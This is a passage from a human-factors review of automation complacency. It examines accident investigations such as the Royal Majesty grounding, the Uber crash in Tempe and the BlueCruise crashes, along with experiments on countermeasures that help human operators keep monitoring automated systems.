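A coincidence also misled the crew. The chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at the right time and place. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy, but he told the captain that the ship had passed it. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

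The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour. The officers expected the GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so a comparison in the first two hours would have looked normal. By the second afternoon the gap should have been about 14 miles, but the chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about one mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. An officer may remember a check he did not make, as the pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

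Before finding overreliance, the investigators ruled out weather, fatigue and drugs. They could not rule out alcohol because the crew gave samples more than 24 hours after the accident. They listed the warnings that the officers had missed. The officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS was better than the other instruments, and it had worked well for three and a half years. The investigators also cited research, including the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues and a 1980 warning by Wiener and Renwick Curry that operators may come to use a backup alarm as their main source of information. They concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

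This description is hard to dispute, but the officers did keep checking the ship's position. They plotted it every hour, but the checks were worthless because they all relied on the same receiver. The cruise line's rules required a check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make it. An evaluator who counted checks would have noticed only that the officers made half as many as required, which did not cause the grounding. The official probable cause also included the line's poor training, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told.

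### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a mapped route. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software detected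 the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and a camera in the car showed her looking towards where she had put it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but its log showed no input.

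An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The car came out of a curve about 243 feet from the point of impact, when the woman was already in the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. That limit looks cautious, because with the braking force that the police measured, the car would have needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 miles an hour, leaving 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to react.

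Uber had also removed or neglected several safeguards:

- **The second operator.** Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber merged the jobs after a new tablet made recording easier.
- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking on, the car missed the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.
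- **Supervision.** A camera filmed every operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward.

The official probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate measures against "automation complacency", its poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

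This case fits Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency unusually well, because the camera recorded the operator's checking, Uber's rules set the standard for it, and the consequence is clear. Whether automation caused her behaviour is harder to establish, because investigators had no comparable recording of her driving by hand, and people also watch videos in ordinary cars. But earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She could hardly have done that while steering, so the automation at least made such a long lapse possible.

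The investigators relied on published research to link distraction to complacency. The evidence they listed for complacency included the 1993 experiments and the grounding of the Royal Majesty, but the report on that grounding had itself cited the 1993 experiments. Accident reports and laboratory studies may therefore agree partly because investigators read the laboratory studies.

### Crashes with partial driving automation

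The Tempe crash involved a trained employee in a prototype, but the NTSB has made similar findings about ordinary drivers using partial automation. It named inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged.

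*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, found that Ford's driver monitoring was still inadequate.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, probably by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance | Alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance and misuse |
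| Contributing causes | The car could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle, whose driver was impaired by alcohol and may have stopped for that reason | Driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which Ford's system allowed |

The finding of overreliance is stronger for San Antonio than for Philadelphia, where a drunk driver using a phone might well have hit the stationary cars without any automation. The report can't separate the effects of alcohol, phone use and automation. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the Philadelphia driver was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence.

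Ford's design also made the drivers' task harder than they may have realized. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 miles an hour. Above 65, the adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual contains general warnings but does not mention this limit.

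A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's gaze and gave a warning after five continuous seconds away from the road, but a brief glance forward reset the timer. The camera also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The Tempe recordings show that such a timer might achieve little. In the last three minutes before the crash, the Uber operator looked down 23 times, and only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. Most of the glances would have ended before a five-second warning sounded, and during the last one it would have sounded at about the moment she looked up.

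### Incident reports and surveys

Accidents are rare, so researchers also collect reports of events that ended harmlessly. Parasuraman and Manzey's review cites an analysis of incidents reported confidentially to NASA in which overreliance on automation was suspected. Of these, 77 percent involved a probable failure to monitor. A high percentage was to be expected, because the analysts had selected incidents that looked like overreliance.

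When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents since 2005 in which trains hit or nearly hit track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. Aerossurance cautions that the figure depends on investigators using the category consistently and that complacency may have been a convenient label. In a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along an open line after lunch because they had walked along it safely that morning. Everyone in the team agreed that complacency was a factor. No automation was involved, so percentages like this one can't be counted as evidence about automated systems. A widely used scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency without defining it, which also makes databases harder to compare.

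In an August 2026 article on allAfrica, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, describes her doctoral survey of controllers in South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, Britain, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. Her main findings included complacency, overreliance on automation and fading manual skills. Automation failures also added to the controllers' workload. Most controllers said their automated systems did not work together and that they used unofficial workarounds, which had led to incidents such as aircraft flying too close to each other. They said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own organizations were already using it.

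The workarounds are probably the most useful finding, because controllers know what they do to get round a faulty system. They are less able to judge their own complacency, since people who have stopped checking are unlikely to notice what they miss. Hendrikse's article also omits the number of respondents and the response rate, both of which matter. If a fifth of the controllers invited to a survey replied and 60 percent of those reported complacency, the share of all invited controllers who would report it could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the others would, to 92 percent, if all of them would.

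Hendrikse began her research because accidents and incidents were rising in South Africa while air traffic control was being modernized. General aviation accidents rose by 69 percent in 2021–22 and incidents by 77 percent. This is weak evidence against the new systems, because there was probably much less flying the year before, during the pandemic, and because general aviation consists largely of private and other light aircraft. Controllers filed more confidential hazard reports in 2023–24, perhaps because there were more hazards or perhaps because controllers had become more willing to report them.

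### Is complacency a folk label?

Some researchers object to the whole concept. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, meaning an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They made three criticisms:

1. The term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things that researchers can measure.
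2. No result could prove it wrong.
3. People easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for.

Dekker had criticized related ideas with David Woods in 2002. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an investigator already knows which signals mattered. The letters "DR" now seem the most important signal aboard the Royal Majesty, but that evening they were small and displayed in another room, and a buoy had just appeared where the crew expected it.

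Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are concepts supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, ratings and bodily signals, and can distinguish them from performance. Complacency was not one of the three, but the same defence applies to it, since experimenters have counted missed failures, compared them with manual performance, and recorded where people look. The second criticism seems wrong for these experiments, because Thackray and Touchstone predicted that an aid would make people miss more conflicts, and it didn't.

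The critics have a stronger case with accident reports, where nobody usually measures the operator's checking and the investigator can apply the label to almost any missed signal. The Doncaster case shows the stretching they complained about. Their first criticism is also fair for the Royal Majesty. An alarm there compared two copies of the same data, which explains far more than the word "overreliance" does and lets an engineer see what to fix. The NTSB gave both explanations, though, and recommended continuous alarms and automatic comparison of independent receivers as well as better training. In Tempe, the camera supplied the measurements the critics ask for.

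One proposed replacement, from a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, is to describe how operators perceive and tolerate risk. She thought this would point to practical remedies, and the rail investigators adopted it. It fits the Doncaster team, who could see that they were on an open line, better than the Royal Majesty's officers, who did not know that there was a risk to tolerate.

### The missing denominator

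Even a perfectly accurate accident report can't show how often operators miss automation failures. Calculating that rate requires the total number of failures, including the ones operators caught, which investigators hardly ever hear about. For example, two cars could have the same number of crashes even if one failed more often and its driver caught more of the failures.

| What happened when the automation failed | Car A | Car B |
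| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver took over in time | 100 | 9,900 |
| The driver was too late, but nothing was in the way | 90 | 90 |
| The driver was too late and crashed | 10 | 10 |
| **Share of failures that drivers missed** | **50%** | **1%** |

Investigators see only the third row, which is the same for both cars. Even if they found that all 20 drivers had relied too much on the automation, they could not tell that drivers of car A miss half of all failures.

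The same gap makes it hard to show that inattention caused the crashes. Suppose that 8 of the 10 drivers who crashed in car A were looking away. If drivers of that car normally look away 20 percent of the time, the crash rate while looking away, relative to the rate while watching, is

(8 / 0.2) / (2 / 0.8) = 16

If drivers normally look away 80 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 1, which means looking away made no difference. The naturalistic driving studies help by measuring this baseline rate.

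Even the accident reports offer glimpses of the missing cases. In both BlueCruise crashes, another driver had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, though the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The reports' findings do not establish whether those drivers were using automation.

The NTSB concluded that the federal government's figures on crashes with partial automation were probably not comprehensive. It found that manufacturers differ in how many of these crashes they report and in how they learn of them, and that the data Ford's cars transmitted did not directly include signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. It recommended that cars with partial automation record when the system was on and what warnings it gave, and that they notify the manufacturer of a crash.

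Better recording helps only if someone also keeps records of the uneventful cases. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 operators using phones by reviewing in-car recordings. They logged a check only when they found a violation, so the company could not tell investigators how many checks it had made.

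## Experiments on ways to keep operators checking

Uber told its operators to watch the road and pointed a camera at them, but the operator in Tempe still spent a third of the driving time looking down. Telling people to keep checking is the easiest countermeasure to complacency and probably the weakest. Most other countermeasures come from the same kinds of simulation that first revealed the problem. Making the automation less consistent worked in these simulations, but no airline would buy a machine that failed irregularly to keep its pilots alert.

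A countermeasure has to help operators catch failures without bringing back all the work that the automation was supposed to remove. Getting operators to look is not enough, since more than a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit the object even though they kept their eyes on the road.

### Practice

Extra practice made little measured difference to how well people monitored automation in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007), though it should have helped if they monitored badly because they were new to the system. The experiment gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of practice with the automated gauges of the three-task flight simulation, then tested them for an hour. Those with more practice caught 51 percent of the automation's failures, and the others caught 49 percent. The published statistics are consistent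 with a true effect of the extra half hour anywhere from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11. In the same experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability caught 59 percent of failures, compared with 41 percent for those whose automation had constant reliability, so the test could detect an effect of that size.

Longer practice made people respond faster but didn't improve detection, probably because an hour of practice with a machine that is usually right also trains people not to check it. Singh and a colleague had earlier found that extra practice at doing the task by hand didn't help either.

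Singh and colleagues also concluded that automation reduced workload, because the average NASA-TLX score fell from 61 before the test to 59 after it. But every participant had the automation, so the fall may only show that people were getting used to the task. The score is also doubtful. Singh and colleagues describe the performance rating, which rose from 60 to 76, as satisfaction with one's own work. If a high rating meant a satisfied participant, it should lower the workload score, not raise it. Reversing that scale gives a fall in workload from 58 to 50.

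### Training with failures

Another approach is to let trainees see the machine fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

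All the students first practised finding faults by hand, for up to four hours. On another day they trained with the aid, and the experimenters warned everyone that it could fail. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure the students knew about both. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It missed another later and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault.

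| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed faults in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The difference in the second row is large, but each group had about ten students. It also shows that a warning alone does little, since the students in the first column were explicitly told that the aid might fail.

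By the second missed fault, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared. The untrained students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training. This is better evidence for a first-failure effect than the gauge experiments provided, perhaps because of how the faults ended. A missed gauge fault cleared itself, whereas a leak in the life-support system continued until a reading left its safe range, so the students presumably found out what they had overlooked.

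Training with missed alarms did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Before accepting a diagnosis, both groups opened about 60 percent of the readings needed to confirm it. Students who eventually rejected the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89 percent of the needed readings all along, while those who followed it had been opening 49 percent. More thorough checking would therefore probably prevent some commission errors, but it would not prevent all of them, because a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

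An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, found the opposite pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the rest. That is sensible, but it means that training has to include a failure of every important function.

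The official summary of Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment supports this claim for instructions, but the claim is too broad for training, since the students who had seen the aid miss faults made far fewer omission errors at the first opportunity. The test came straight after training in which the aid had failed on one fault in five, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. An operator whose aid then works perfectly for two years may well lose it.

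Training people to divide their attention deliberately has less support. Parasuraman's group had people practise shifting priority from one task to another, and found only a trend towards better monitoring.

### Handing the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) directly tested Bainbridge's 1983 suggestion that operators should take manual control for a while in every shift. Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand for three half-hour sessions while the computer monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

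For the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the automation's failures. Two groups then took over the gauges manually for ten minutes. Both caught significantly more failures afterward, and the improvement was visible for up to 40 minutes of further supervision. The second group's version interrupts only the operators who need it, but it requires some way of measuring how well each operator is monitoring. The experimenters knew when every simulated fault occurred, but an airline would not have that information.

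The manual period may have worked by reminding people what a fault looks like, by showing them how often faults occur, or by hinting that the experimenters cared about the gauges. The explanation matters because the effect of a hint would probably wear off.

Designers have also tried to time the handover by the operator's state. In the first of two experiments in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used electrodes to record the brain rhythms of 40 students. A computer updated an index of engagement every two seconds and used it to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic. The index was the strength of the fast beta rhythm divided by that of the slower alpha and theta rhythms.

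Half of the students controlled the switching through their own brain activity. Each of the others received the switching pattern of a student in the first group. Both groups therefore had the same amount of automation and differed only in whether its timing followed their own brain activity. The timing made no significant difference to performance, including the detection of failures in a separate automated task. But among students with high scores for complacency potential, those who controlled the switching had better situation awareness.

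The 1996 experiment may have succeeded where Bailey's failed because it gave operators back the task they had been neglecting. Taking over the joystick gives them no reason to look at the gauges. Bailey's experiment also could not show whether switching was better than leaving the automation on, because both groups experienced switching.

In the second experiment, students pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. These students, who also had to decide when to delegate, managed fuel worse and reported a higher workload than students who got the same pattern of help without asking for it. Bailey and colleagues also found that the students who pressed the button most often tracked worst, although they may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

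### Handovers by consent in the US Army

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) examined two questions with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours: whether a machine should ask before it takes a task, and whether it should explain itself. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation. A model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks they faced, in place of the body sensors that a real system would need. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system automated whichever task would reduce their workload most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system gave a task back.

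Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. The system either switched tasks by itself or suggested a switch and waited for the aviator's consent. In half of the conditions, an extra panel displayed the estimated workload and the limits.

| | No panel, automatic | No panel, by consent | Panel, automatic | Panel, by consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload (raw TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
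| Score on watching warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Freeze probes, understanding | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Freeze probes, predicting | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload, and recommended hiding it during demanding phases of flight. Their averages don't support this. Workload ratings hardly differed between the conditions, and the aviators multitasked more efficiently and watched the lights slightly better with the panel. For the statistical analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant more workload, then combined them with the other measures. These steps can make it easy to mistake the direction of an effect. The averages also contradict the conclusion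 that hiding the panel helped aviators predict what would happen next, because they scored much higher on those questions with the panel.

The case for consent is stronger, because aviators understood the situation better when they had approved each switch, with or without the panel. Part of that gain may be trivial, though, since one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a person who had approved the switch is likely to remember.

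The bottom row bears most directly on complacency. Vogl and colleagues counted less time looking at an automated task as a sign of healthy trust, and on that basis found consent better than automatic switching. But the automation performed at only about 80 percent, so less looking could equally mean that the aviators had stopped supervising it. Measuring whether they noticed the automation's mistakes would settle the matter, but the experiment did not do this.

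### Showing how sure the aid is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70 percent of the time cannot tell which advice to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter proposed displaying the aid's confidence in each case and updating it continually. They tested this with pilots using a decision aid for icing, the same problem Sarter and Schroeder had studied. Pilots who could see the changing confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

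A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where the benefit comes from and what it depends on. Suppose that the aid is right in 70 percent of cases and a pilot alone would be right in 60 percent. Following every recommendation gives 70 percent. Now suppose that the display splits the cases into two equal halves, one in which the aid is right 95 percent of the time and one in which it is right 45 percent of the time. A pilot who follows the aid in the first half and decides alone in the second will be right in

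(95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5 percent

of cases. The 7.5-point gain assumes that the pilot is as good in the second half as in the first. If the cases that confuse the aid also confuse the pilot, who then gets only 45 percent of them right, the average drops to (95 + 45) / 2 = 70 percent and the display has achieved nothing. It would do harm if the aid were confident and wrong, as it would be if a failed sensor went on giving plausible readings.

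### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers call a system transparent if operators can see what it is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency with licensed crews in three experiments on a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the workings of small automatic functions throughout the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The third experiment found no such benefit when an automated system carried out whole procedures and a dedicated display showed its activity.

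Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle to systems that act as agents. One possible reason is that a symbol can show an interlock's simple state, whereas following the plans and intermediate results of a system working through a procedure takes nearly as much attention as doing the procedure. A chatbot that explains its recommendation at length would have the same drawback.

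Wickens (2021) was more optimistic in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk to NASA. He contrasted two remedies for the lumberjack effect. One is to automate less, which he illustrated with a simulated robotic arm. The arm moved better under an autopilot than when operators steered it along a guidance line. After six trials without an error, the experimenters fed in wrong coordinates that led towards a table, and the operators with the autopilot did worst. The guidance line gave some of the benefit with very little of the harm, but Wickens objected that automating less gives up part of the gain.

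The other remedy is to add a display. Fitri Trapsilawati tested it in Singapore with 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a climb that would put the aircraft in conflict with another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, with altitudes shown only as numbers. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft climbing and descending.

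Without the side view, participants resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed than when its advice was correct. The side view removed most of that loss, slightly improved routine performance, and led to better answers to freeze probes. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", a remedy for failures that has no drawback when the automation works.

That result is promising, but the side view differs from what most people mean by transparency. It gave controllers an independent way to see whether a climb was safe, without explaining the aid's reasoning. The Army's panel showed why the machine switched tasks but gave no evidence of whether it was doing them properly. Designers who want operators to catch errors should probably use the display space for that kind of evidence.

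### Accountability and attention reminders

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether social pressure reduces errors with an automated aid. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than other students. What people are accountable for matters, since someone who has to justify their speed has good reason to accept the computer's first suggestion. In Mosier's earlier simulator work with airline pilots, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were also more likely to cross-check it, though they may simply have been more careful people.

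It is uncertain how much this accountability would add at work. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the prospect of an interview changes their situation. Pilots, ship's officers and radiologists already answer for their mistakes, and pilots may die as a result of theirs. More blame after a failure could also make people less willing to report the small lapses that airlines learn from. Accountability would be more useful if it applied to the checking itself, for example if an airline reviewed how crews verified an alert whether or not the alert was right.

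Car makers monitor the driver directly. A steering-wheel sensor or a camera detects inattention, the car issues increasingly urgent warnings, and some cars then temporarily lock the driver out of the automation. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. The warnings and the threat of a lockout clearly changed the drivers' behaviour. As the weeks passed, they learned to respond to the first warning and let fewer escalate.

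The drivers had learned to end the warning by nudging the wheel, which works whether or not they then watch the road. A camera is harder to fool than a steering sensor, although Ford's camera was still easy to fool.

Reminders work best as a minimum safeguard. They can wake a dozing driver, but drivers can't learn from them that the car will not stop for the vehicle ahead.

### What each countermeasure achieved

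Experimenters have measured the drawbacks of these countermeasures much less often than their benefits, so several entries in the last column are inferred from what the operators had to do.

| Countermeasure | Where researchers tested it | Effect on catching failures | Effect on workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer practice | Flight simulation, non-pilots | None found (51% against 49%) | None established |
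| Missed alarms in training | Spacecraft simulation, students | Far fewer misses at the first failure, but no fewer wrong diagnoses followed | About a third more checks |
| Training in dividing attention | Laboratory | A trend only | Not established |
| Ten minutes of manual control | Flight simulation | Better detection afterwards | One more manual task for ten minutes |
| Switching another task by brain signals | Flight simulation, students | None found | Lower than when students did the switching |
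| Switching tasks by consent | Desktop simulation, Army aviators | Not measured | No difference in ratings |
| Displaying the aid's confidence | Icing simulation, pilots | Fewer stalls | One more thing to read |
| Displaying what small automatic functions are doing | Nuclear simulator, licensed crews | Better performance in both experiments | Not established |
| Displaying what a procedure system is doing | Nuclear simulator, licensed crews | No benefit found | Not established |
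| Side view of air traffic | Simulation, people with control experience | Much smaller loss at the first failure | One more display to scan |
| Accountability for accuracy | Laboratory, students | Fewer errors of both kinds | Probably more effort |
| Attention reminders | Test track and public roads | Eyes back on the road, but 28% of drivers on the track still crashed | Frequent small interruptions |
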